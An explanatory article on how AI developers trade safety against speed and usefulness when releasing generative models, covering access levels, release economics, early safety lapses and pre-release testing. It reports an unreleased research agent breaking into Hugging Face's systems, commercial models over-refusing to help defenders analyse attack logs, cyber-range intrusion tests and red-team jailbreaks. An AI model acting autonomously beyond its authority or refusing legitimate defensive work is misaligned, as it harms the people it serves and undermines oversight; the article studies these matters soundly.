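# How Developers Weigh Safety Against Speed and Usefulness When Releasing Generative Models

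## What a release is and what developers weigh

A generative model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that produces text, images, code, sound or actions in response to an input. Releasing a model means making it available to others after it has been trained. A company such as OpenAI, Google or Meta has to decide whether to release a model, when, to whom and with what restrictions. More testing may reveal a fault before it hurts anyone, but it also delays a useful product for people who want it and may let a competitor release first. Restrictions that stop criminals also tend to stop some honest users.

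Most current models are networks of simple units joined by connections, and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Developers train a model by running it on billions or trillions of examples and adjusting the weights after each mistake. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with advice from more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Training produces a file of weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model or change its behavior by fine-tuning it, which means training it further. A hospital might fine-tune a general model to take medical notes, and someone else might fine-tune the same model until it no longer refuses to help with fraud.

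Most people never handle the weights directly. They use a system, which is a model plus the software around it. Bengio and colleagues give the example that GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. Other programs reach a model through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules for how one program sends requests to another. A shop's customer-service bot, for example, can send each question to a model on the developer's machines and get an answer back without the shop having a copy of the weights.

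Developers also add safeguards, which are measures that reduce harm from a model. They train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, watch accounts for abuse, and cap how much each user can generate. Users can delete a filter that comes as code alongside downloaded weights, but not one that runs on the developer's own server.

### Six levels of access

Arguments about release often come down to "open" against "closed", terms that Irene Solaiman, who works on policy at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, considered too crude. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) examines generative systems that developers made public between 2018 and 2022 and sets out six levels of access. The table shows how each level affects four powers over the model.

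| Level | Who can use it | Who can inspect it | Who can alter it | Who can withdraw it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | The developer's staff, sometimes one team | The same staff | The same staff | The developer, though outsiders have nothing to lose | Imagen, Google's image generator |
| Gradual or staged | A group that grows step by step | Depends on the step | Depends on the step | The developer, until the weights get out | Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator |
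| Hosted | People the developer admits to a website or app | Outsiders see only inputs and outputs | The developer | The developer | Midjourney, an image generator |
| API | Programmers the developer admits, and their customers | Outsiders can query it systematically | The developer, and customers if the API offers fine-tuning | The developer, for everyone or for one account | GPT-3, OpenAI's language model |
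| Downloadable | Anyone with a copy and the hardware | The same people, though without all the training material | The same people | Nobody, once copies circulate | OPT-175B, Meta's language model |
| Fully open | Anyone with the hardware | Anyone, including the data and the training code | Anyone | Nobody | GPT-J, from the research collective EleutherAI |

Staged release differs from the other rows because it describes moving through them over time. The best-known case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in four sizes during 2019, with Solaiman leading the work. A staged release can also end early. Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion on its own servers and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

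A developer can combine several of these levels with gating, which means choosing who gets access. Gating works tolerably for a hosted model, since the developer can revoke an account. It works much less well for weights, because an approved researcher can pass the file to a colleague and the developer will probably never know. Gating still hinders casual sharing, so Solaiman does not dismiss it.

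An API lets outsiders learn more about a model than hosted access does, though the two look alike from outside. For example, EleutherAI's testing software let people work out the sizes of GPT-3 models through OpenAI's API. Bengio and colleagues use a later scale that divides API access by whether customers can fine-tune the model or only send requests (their examples are GPT-5 and Claude 4, respectively). The scale also divides models whose parts are all published by whether the licence restricts their use, and it has no level for staged release.

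The largest step in the table is from API to download. When critics pointed out that Galactica, a language model from Meta, could produce disinformation, Meta took down the public demo within three days. A developer cannot take back copies of a model that people have already downloaded. But a developer's control also has a drawback for users, because a developer that can withdraw a model can also change it without notice, and a business that built a product on last month's version then has to adapt.

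A closed release is not necessarily the safest. Solaiman told Hendrix (2023), in *Responsible Release and Accountability for Generative AI Systems*, that "no one spot along the gradient is the safest possible release", because outsiders do much of the safety research and need models to study. For example, University of Maryland researchers tested their method for watermarking AI text (hiding a detectable pattern in it) on OPT because Meta had let people download it.

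### Available but hard to use, and the reverse

The six levels describe what a developer has made available, not whether anyone can use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes availability from access, which depends on three things: resources (chips, electricity, the price per request), technical usability (an interface that a non-programmer can handle) and utility (whether the model is useful to a particular user, in that user's language).

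Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, but running it can be expensive. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B at its original numerical precision takes at least 11 NVIDIA H100 chips, or 12 for the longest inputs, at about $25,000 each. That is roughly $300,000 before servers and power. OpenAI, which does not release GPT-4's weights, charged $30 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of GPT-4 output at the time, so the same money would have bought about ten billion tokens. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) notes that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and advised running it on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips used for such models.

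ChatGPT's weights are closed, but anyone can use it by typing into a text box. In *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman (2025) describes asking a room of people how they used language models. Far fewer ran one themselves than typed into an app. She also notes that the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in January 2025 had used ChatGPT while planning the attack, which she attributes to the ease of the interface rather than anything special about the model.

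So the number of people who can benefit from a model, or do damage with it, depends on ease of use at least as much as on the row in the table. However, expensive hardware is not a safeguard, because users can rent chips by the hour, and other companies already sold access to Llama 3.1 405B through their own APIs. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, also offered small versions of its R1 model, some of which run on a personal computer.

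### Safety, speed and usefulness

Developers weigh three goods when they choose a level and a date. Each needs a measure, or the argument turns into one about words.

Safety means low expected harm, which is calculated by multiplying the probability of each kind of damage a release could do by its severity, then adding the results. Bengio and colleagues also define risk in terms of probability and severity. The harm may come from misuse, as when a fraudster writes scam messages with the model, or from a fault, as when the model gives a patient the wrong dose. It may also come from the model's own unauthorised actions, which became a practical concern once developers began to build agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision.

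In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into parts of its infrastructure. According to Commey, OpenAI's investigation identified the main driver as one of its own unreleased research models, which it was testing with reduced safeguards. Withholding a model therefore does not reduce its expected harm to zero. Expected harm also depends on more than capability. Hugging Face once removed a weak model called GPT-4chan from its platform because someone had fine-tuned it on one of the nastiest forums on the internet and its output was similarly nasty.

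Speed is the time from a trained model to its release, which public dates do not fully capture. Commey collected release records and found that the weights of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss were all released on the day of the announcement, while Kimi K3's weights followed after eleven days. These delays are counted from the announcement, so a developer that tested a finished model privately for six months, then announced and published it on the same day, would show a delay of zero days. A model can also have more than one release date, as Kimi K3 was available to users on Moonshot's servers from the start, before its weights were released.

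Usefulness depends on how many tasks a model does well and how many harmless requests it serves. Even a very capable model is less useful if it refuses harmless requests, a failing called over-refusal. Hugging Face encountered this while investigating the break-in. Its staff asked commercial models, through their APIs, to help analyse records of more than 17,000 attacker actions. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the team finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own machines.

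Safety, speed and usefulness often conflict. An extra month of testing delays a release by a month, and a filter strict enough to catch most attempts at misuse will also block some homework. But reliability, in the sense of doing the intended job consistently, improves both safety and usefulness. Fixing a coding model that deletes the wrong files, for example, makes it safer and more useful. Over-refusal can reduce safety as well as usefulness, as it did when models refused to help the defenders at Hugging Face.

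Releasing a model sooner can also make people safer if the right users get it first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was the first to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion from end to end in tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser before the model was available to the public. Giving Mozilla access later would have left those vulnerabilities unfixed for longer.

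### When is another month of testing worth it?

A small calculation shows how the pieces fit together. The numbers are invented, purely as an illustration.

Suppose a developer can release a finished model today or test it for another month. A month's delay causes a loss of *b* = 1, which covers the benefits users miss and the sales the developer loses. The model has a serious fault with probability *p* = 0.05. If the fault is there, a month of testing finds it with probability *q* = 0.4, and the developer then fixes it with no further loss. If the fault reaches the public, it does harm *H* = 100, as bad as a hundred months of delay.

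Testing pays off only when the fault exists and the test finds it. The month is therefore worth

*p* × *q* × *H* = 0.05 × 0.4 × 100 = 2.

That is more than the delay costs, so the developer should wait.

Suppose the month turns up nothing. The testers have now tried their best ideas, and *q* for the next month falls to 0.1. The same sum gives 0.5, which is less than 1, so the developer should release. (Strictly, *p* has fallen too. A clean month is mild evidence that the model is sound, and Bayes' rule takes *p* from 0.05 to about 0.03, which makes the second month worth only about 0.3. The decision is the same.)

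Now let the developer keep the model on its own servers, where it can spot trouble and withdraw the model, so that it suffers only 30% of *H*. The first month of testing is then worth 0.05 × 0.4 × 30 = 0.6, and the developer should release at once. With these numbers, withdrawal has to prevent at least half of the harm before it can replace the first month of testing. Adding the cost of delay to the harm that still gets through gives the expected total for each plan:

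| | Release at once | Test for one month | Test for two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot withdraw the model | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Can withdraw it, at 30% of the harm | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.8 |

The best plan in the top row still has an expected harm of 3, in addition to the 1 for delay. A developer that releases after a month has judged that more testing isn't worth the delay, but it hasn't shown that its model is safe.

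Developers can also reject a worthwhile test if they decide one month at a time. A slow test might have a 0.1 chance of finding the fault in its first month and, failing that, a 0.6 chance in its second. The first month alone then has an expected benefit of 0.5, which seems too small to justify it. Both months together have an expected benefit of 3.2, which exceeds the loss of 2 from running the test.

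The sums also assume that whoever decides also pays. In the release model that Commey builds, a private laboratory maximises its profit minus χ times the harm, where χ is the share of the harm that falls on the laboratory itself. Put χ = 0.3 into the example and the first month of testing is worth 0.6 to the developer, exactly the figure for a model that it can withdraw. The developer reaches the same decision, to release at once, but for the public the two cases are very different. Withdrawal prevents 70 units of harm; a low χ leaves other people to suffer them. Bengio and colleagues say that AI developers currently bear only part of the potential cost of the risks they create. (The same goes for *b*. A developer that counts its own lost sales and ignores what users miss will put the cost of delay too low, and that error favours waiting.)

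Competitors also affect the decision. If a rival is about to release a comparable model, some of the harm will happen whatever the developer does, and the developer will lose more customers by waiting. Both effects favour release, which can start a race between developers.

Commey's central point is that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get something similar. A well-funded attacker may steal or buy a substitute before a small defender can get one. Landolt and colleagues have a similar worry but reach a different recommendation. In their calculations, the best policy is to give defenders the model first, for a limited time. An attacker only has to find a flaw and exploit it, while a defender has to find it, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for people to install it, so giving both sides the same model on the same day leaves the defender behind. This result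 covers only cybersecurity and relies on capability estimates from a panel of language models, so it is better evidence that defenders should get a head start than for how many weeks it should last.

The weakest part of the example is its assumption that the developer can put numbers on *p* and *q*. With everything else fixed, the developer should wait if *p* is above 0.025 and release at once if it is below. For a fault that nobody has yet seen, it is hard to imagine what evidence would distinguish a 5% chance from a 2% one. Larger decision models have the same problem. Commey compared four release policies across thousands of combinations of made-up inputs. Keeping the model under the developer's control came out best in 7.7% of them when the inputs could vary only a little and in 32.3% when they could vary a lot.

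## The claim that safety was neglected in the early years

A developer that releases a model early may have weighed the risks and accepted them, or it may hardly have looked at them. Critics of the industry often say that developers hardly looked, at least until about 2024. The complaint runs four claims together:

- Few people and little money went to safety.
- Companies shipped products with faults that they knew about or could easily have found.
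- Safety work came after training, when developers could change less.
- Companies broke their promises about safety.

Each claim needs its own evidence, since some can be true while others are false. For example, a company could spend a lot on safety research and still release a rude chatbot.

### How much of the work was on safety

Developers rarely published what they spent on safety in these years, so most estimates count research papers. The counts disagree enormously.

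Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) classed 2% of all AI research as safety research, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. American authors published 172,621 AI papers between 2017 and 2021, of which 5% were on safety, while the share for Chinese authors was 1%. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) finds that only nine of the papers accepted at three of the main machine-learning conferences in 2019 were on safety, or 0.3%. The share reached 8.3% in 2026, rising especially steeply between 2023 and 2024. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a much higher share, about 12%. It counts 1,178 papers on safety or reliability among the 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six universities produced between January 2020 and March 2025.

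Much of the gap probably comes from definitions. ETO had to write its own definition of safety research because the field had no accepted one. For the conference count, a language model read each title and abstract and put the paper in one of four categories. The safety category was for work on the most advanced models and on models that pursue the wrong goals. Work on truthfulness or fairness went in a different category. A 2021 paper on why language models make things up would therefore not count as safety, although this was the fault that embarrassed both Meta and Google. The count also leaves out blog posts, reports and workshop papers, where a good deal of safety research appears.

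Figures for staff are less complete. Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) reports that OpenAI's Superalignment team, set up to find ways to control AI systems smarter than any human, had about 25 members when the company disbanded it in May 2024. OpenAI had roughly 770 employees the previous November, so the team made up about 3% of the company, though other staff worked on filters and abuse monitoring. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reports that nearly half of the people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system about as capable as a person at most things, had left by August of that year. The estimate came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned in protest, who said the number had fallen from about 30 to 16.

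The claim holds for work on the dangers of future, more powerful models, which was a very small part of the field in 2019. It is much weaker for safety in the everyday sense, which was the subject of about one in eight papers from leading companies and universities. Nobody has shown what the right share would have been. The language models of 2019 struggled to stay on topic for a page, so there was less safety work to do.

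The companies look worse on research into what happens once people use a model. Only 4% of the corporate papers in *Real-World Gaps* dealt with high-stakes risks of that kind, compared with 6% of the academic papers.

### Products that shipped with known faults

In November 2022, Meta withdrew the demo of its language model Galactica after three days. Meta had trained the model on data that included 48 million scientific papers. VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) reports that Meta advertised it as able to summarise academic literature, solve maths problems and write encyclopedia articles. Users soon got it to produce fluent nonsense in the style of a scientific paper, some of it offensive.

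Meta's researchers had measured this weakness beforehand. *Galactica* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, reports results on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. The largest version picked the true answer 26% of the time, compared with 21% for OPT-175B, Meta's earlier model, and a little over 20% for random guessing. The paper states that "absolute performance is still low". It also lists a layer for checking the model's output as future work and calls such a layer critical for real products.

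Yet the researchers hadn't ignored safety. They tested Galactica for stereotypes and toxic language, and it did better than its rivals on most measures. One test records how often a model prefers the more stereotyped of two sentences, so 50% is ideal. Galactica scored 60.5% and OPT-175B scored 69.5%. But the good results were for offensive language, and the main complaint about Galactica was that it produced false science.

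Joelle Pineau, who ran AI research at Meta, told VentureBeat a year later that Galactica was a research project and that people had wrongly treated it as a product. She also said that it made things up less than other models did, and that Meta had since learned to publish a guide to responsible use with each release. Her defence is only half convincing, because Meta's advertising created much of the expectation that Galactica was a product. But she is right that Galactica wasn't unusual. Two weeks after Galactica's release, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also made things up, and it reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in two months. OpenAI had at least admitted the problem prominently in its announcement.

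Microsoft had more warning than Meta, because a user appears to have complained in public before the release. In February 2023 Microsoft opened a new version of its Bing search engine, with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, to a limited group. Within days the chatbot had told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that its name was Sydney and that it loved him. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) describes a post on Microsoft's support forum from 23 November 2022, in which a user in India quoted abusive replies, strikingly similar to the new Bing chatbot's, from a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney. Mollman could not confirm that the quoted replies were genuine, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was an older chat feature, based on earlier models, which it had begun testing in India in late 2020.

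Two other reports make it hard for Microsoft to claim ignorance. The company had spent months tuning its models to stop aggressive replies that dated back to November, according to The Star's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023). TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to slow down.

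Windows Central's *New Bing's 'Sydney' personality was secretly in testing for years by Microsoft* notes that Jordi Ribas, who ran search at Microsoft, explained that very long chats could confuse the model, so the company capped them at five exchanges per session and fifty a day. Such a cap takes little time to build, and testers could probably have discovered the need for it by chatting with the model for an afternoon.

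Google's staff were blunter about Bard, the chatbot launched in March 2023 to catch up with ChatGPT. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reprints a Bloomberg investigation that drew on accounts from 18 current and former workers. Google had asked employees to try Bard before the launch, and one called it "a pathological liar". Another asked it how to land a plane and regularly got advice that would lead to a crash. A third thought its answers on scuba diving would probably kill or seriously injure someone. SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes another internal message: "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch."

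Google also had a formal warning. According to 9to5Google, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at the company, reportedly overruled a risk evaluation that had found Bard unready. Gennai replied that the decision wasn't hers alone. She said she added risks to the reviewers' list and passed it to senior executives, who approved a limited launch labelled as an experiment. Bard did carry a notice that it might give inaccurate information. So Google's leaders had considered the risk, but they did so in a hurry and went against their own reviewers' advice.

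Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had narrowed the gap between Claude and what the public could already use. The timing makes this account plausible, and the delay must have hurt Anthropic's business considerably, since it gave OpenAI the chance to define the market. But the account is Anthropic's own, and the company has a strong incentive to give it because it markets itself as cautious.

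### Could the companies have found out in the laboratory?

On the day of the Bing launch, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that a developer could not fit AI to human preferences and social norms in a lab (Fortune, 2023). After Roose's exchange with Sydney, Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told him that faults like these "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Mollman (2023) reported in *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing* that both Microsoft and OpenAI gave user feedback as one reason for releasing the technology to the public.

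The argument is sound for rare faults. If a fault appears once in a million conversations, a team that runs 5,000 test conversations has about a 0.5% chance of seeing it, while a product that handles a million conversations a day will show it about once a day. Users also try things that no tester thinks of.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry, answered that Microsoft had already seen the fault. He wrote that he first took the November complaint for a hoax, because it seemed too embarrassing to be true, but then concluded that it was real. The same answer applies to the other two products. Google's employees had encountered Bard's dangerous advice during ordinary trials, and Meta had quantified Galactica's unreliability in its own paper. These faults were common enough to appear within a few dozen conversations, so the argument from use is a poor defence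 of these releases, even though it is a good defence of releasing models in general.

A better defence is that the stakes were low. Once a developer knows about a fault, another month of testing would reveal little more, and it has to choose between fixing the fault and accepting the harm. A search engine that insults a journalist does little harm, especially when only a limited group can use it. Bad advice on scuba diving is harder to excuse, although none of these reports describes anyone being hurt by following it. Still, it is well established that companies released Galactica and Bard with faults they knew about, and very likely that the same is true of Bing.

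### Safety work after training

The order of the work matters because training is hard to undo. A developer can teach a finished model to refuse a request, but what the model has learned remains in the weights, and someone with a copy may be able to recover it by fine-tuning. Removing material from the training data prevents the model from learning it.

The most serious failure of this kind involved LAION-5B, a dataset that the German non-profit LAION published in March 2022. It listed more than five billion links to images, with captions. Stability AI used part of it to train Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that some of the links led to child sexual abuse images.

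Five billion images are too many to check by eye, and the law usually forbids anyone to view images of child abuse, so Thiel used LAION's own scores for how likely each image was to be unsafe to pick out suspicious links. He then ran those links through PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, and a Canadian child-protection centre helped confirm the results. He found 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside parties had confirmed 1,008.

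That is fewer than one link in a million, but each confirmed entry is a record of a crime against a child, and Thiel warned that such images can influence what a model produces. Someone could have run much the same check before training, since PhotoDNA dates from 2009. Abeba Birhane, Vinay Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe had also published a warning in October 2021, in *Multimodal datasets*, after finding pornography and depictions of rape in an earlier and smaller LAION collection. LAION took its list offline after Thiel's report and issued a cleaned version in August 2024, but neither step changed the models that people had already trained on the old list and downloaded.

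OpenAI had taken more care with DALL-E 2, an image generator it introduced in April 2022, less than a week after LAION-5B came out. *DALL·E 2 Pre-Training Mitigations* (2022) describes how the company trained classifiers to recognise violent and sexual images, then deleted the images they flagged before training the generator. OpenAI set the filters to delete too much rather than too little, reasoning that it could train a model on more data later but would struggle to remove what the model had already learned.

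The filters removed more pictures of women than of men, presumably because more of the sexual images showed women. Captions containing the word "woman" fell by 14%, compared with 6% for "man". A model trained on the remaining images would have drawn men even more often than one trained on the unfiltered data. OpenAI looked for this kind of problem and corrected it before release by giving more weight during training to images like those the filters had thinned out. This disproves the claim that safety work always came last, and it makes the LAION case look worse because it shows what a developer could do in the same year.

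Language models fit the claim better. OpenAI's best-known early safety work on them was InstructGPT, a set of models that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues presented in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They started from finished GPT-3 models and went through three steps:

1. Paid contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on those answers.
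2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings.
3. The researchers trained the first model further, using the predicted ranking as a score to maximise.

The method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, worked well. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, the InstructGPT models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. They also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful.

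The fine-tuning stages for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. This figure can fairly be read as evidence that safety received few resources, or that a small amount of computation achieved a lot. InstructGPT also improved usefulness at least as much as safety, because the researchers told the contractors to put helpfulness first when they produced the training data. The fine-tuning changed how GPT-3 responded to ordinary users but removed none of the abilities a hostile user could exploit. When explicitly asked for a toxic reply, the new models were more toxic than GPT-3 because they had become better at following instructions.

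The evidence therefore varies by developer and type of model. LAION and Stability AI did too little safety work before training. OpenAI did a good deal before training DALL-E 2, but its main safety effort on GPT-3 came after training.

### The promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means computing power, mostly time on specialised chips. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, an outside commentary that was deeply sceptical of the team's research plan, still called the pledge "a real and meaningful commitment of serious firepower".

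Ten months later the team no longer existed. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn that it had never received anything close to 20%. Its allowance in the company's quarterly budget was far smaller, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team did publish research in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

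Whether OpenAI broke its pledge depends partly on how the 20% was meant to be calculated. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and nearly everything in the fourth. If it meant 20% every year, the sources' account clearly shows a breach. If nearly everything was due in the fourth year, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing until 2026 and still claimed to be on schedule. The pledge was also based on what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would have become a smaller share of the company's total as OpenAI bought more chips.

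Making such a loose promise was itself a fault, and the refused requests look bad on any reading. If the company intended to supply a fifth of its 2023 compute within four years, it had no obvious reason to keep turning down the team that was supposed to receive it.

Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever's departure. He wrote on X that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Goldman (2024) reports that he ended the thread by urging OpenAI's staff to act with the gravity their work deserved. Leike was well placed to know because he had run the team. He also had a stake, since he was complaining about his own team's share of compute, and within weeks he joined Anthropic, a competitor.

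Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to grow with the stakes of each model. They said OpenAI would rely more on rigorous testing of the models it was building and less on theories about future ones. This is a defensible approach to safety research, but in Kahn's account they did not address the missing compute, and OpenAI did not answer his request for comment.

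Kahn's sources, all anonymous, disagreed about the timing of the shortage. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and Altman returned within days, while another said the team had been short from the beginning. Nobody disputed the shortage itself, so it seems fair to conclude that OpenAI did not keep this promise in any sense its audience would have recognised. But this was one promise by one company, and it doesn't establish that developers in general broke theirs.

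### What former staff have said since

Former employees have given a growing amount of testimony since 2024, but it may be skewed because people who leave angry are more likely to talk than people who leave content. On the other hand, OpenAI used to make departing staff sign an agreement that let it take back their shares if they criticised the company. Altman said in May 2024 that he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company would fix it. Until then, former employees with doubts had a strong financial reason to keep quiet, so we can infer little from the early silence.

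Fortune (2025) describes *The OpenAI Files*, in which two watchdog groups gathered insider accounts, legal documents and press reports that cast doubt on OpenAI's commitment to safety. The groups were campaigning for changes to how OpenAI is run, and much of their material was already public, so the collection adds less independent evidence than its size suggests. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, an unnamed former member of OpenAI's safety staff said in 2026 that the company's safety culture was inherently broken and that Silicon Valley should learn from experts in nuclear engineering and aviation. The article doesn't give the person's name or dates of employment, so readers can't tell whether they worked at OpenAI in its early years.

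Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* lists several safety leaders who left OpenAI before August 2026, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, but does not give their reasons. It also quotes Helen Toner, who saw OpenAI's decision that month to pause some of its work as a positive sign. Her praise is more persuasive than it would be from a friend of the company because she sat on the board that dismissed Altman in 2023.

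In March 2025, Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI until October 2024, objected when the company described its caution over GPT-2 in 2019 as something it had since outgrown. He had worked on that release, so he was defending his own record. He argued that releasing the model in steps had been reasonable given what people knew at the time, and he worried that OpenAI now wanted overwhelming proof of imminent danger before acting. If he is right, OpenAI was in one respect more careful in 2019 than in 2025, which complicates the usual story of early neglect.

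## How models are tested before release

Before a model is released, developers and outside testers run evaluations, which test what it can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Google's staff found Bard's faults by chatting with it, but testers use evaluations for questions that chatting won't answer, such as whether a model can break into a company's network and whether it would try to without being asked.

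Testers start with a possible harm, such as a criminal using the model to attack a business. They choose tasks that represent the harm and try to get the model's best performance on them. Next they attack the model's safeguards and watch how it behaves on ordinary tasks. They also compare the results with those of people and earlier models, and often with a capability threshold the developer set in advance. Most of this work falls into four kinds of test, which support different conclusions.

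| Kind of test | What testers do | What the result can show | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | Set the model hard tasks, usually with its safeguards off | The model can do at least this much | Whether it could do more with more time or better tools |
| Safeguard test | Try to get forbidden help past the refusals and filters | A way through exists, and how long skilled people took to find it | Whether there are other ways through |
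| Alignment test | Give the model work and look for actions that nobody authorised | How often it misbehaves in those settings | How it behaves elsewhere |
| Human uplift trial | Give some people the model and others only their usual tools | How much the model helps those people | How much it would help experts, or how much a later model would help |

### Choosing tasks and getting the best performance

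The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on network attacks since 2023. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a vulnerable machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. These are easy to score because the model either gets the text or doesn't, but each covers only one skill, and a real attacker has to combine dozens of steps. So AISI also builds simulated networks, called ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

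According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level cyber challenges in April 2026. No model had solved any of them before April 2025. Mythos Preview also finished a cyber range called The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish the range, in 2 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, adds that this version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts.

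Ten attempts are too few to rank models that score this closely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and two with a rate from about 3% to 56%. Chance could also explain the rise from three to six. But one success is enough to show that a model can do something, and no earlier model had completed Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. Failures are harder to interpret. The April version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of the network, so its failure revealed little about its skill with the equipment.

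Getting the best performance out of a model, which testers call elicitation, takes time and money. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its cyber ranges, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit. A tester with a lower token limit would have measured weaker performance. AISI's ranges were also easier than many real networks, since they had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access.

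AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. It expected no model released in 2026 to beat the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. But in December AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168. The range still had no human defenders, and AISI had turned off one of the standard Windows protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. A faulty router setting also let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended. The result is therefore strong evidence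 of what the models can do after getting in, but little evidence of whether they could get in unaided.

### Safeguards and unrequested behaviour

Testers usually switch off a model's safeguards when measuring its capabilities, so a high score doesn't show what a criminal could get from the released product. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes a sceptical argument that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on many tests, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. GPT-5.5's safeguards may have helped prevent one.

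To test safeguards, red-teamers look for a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules. The UK government announced in December 2025 that the AI Security Institute's red-teamers had needed several hours to find one for a newer model, compared with minutes for its predecessor. That is roughly a 40-fold improvement, but the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* also says that every system tested remained vulnerable to some kind of bypass. Several hours of expert work will put off a casual user but not a determined group, which has to succeed only once and can then share the method. OpenAI also retries old jailbreaks on each new model, which catches old faults that have come back but can't find new ones. Testers of open-weight models also need to try deliberately altered versions.

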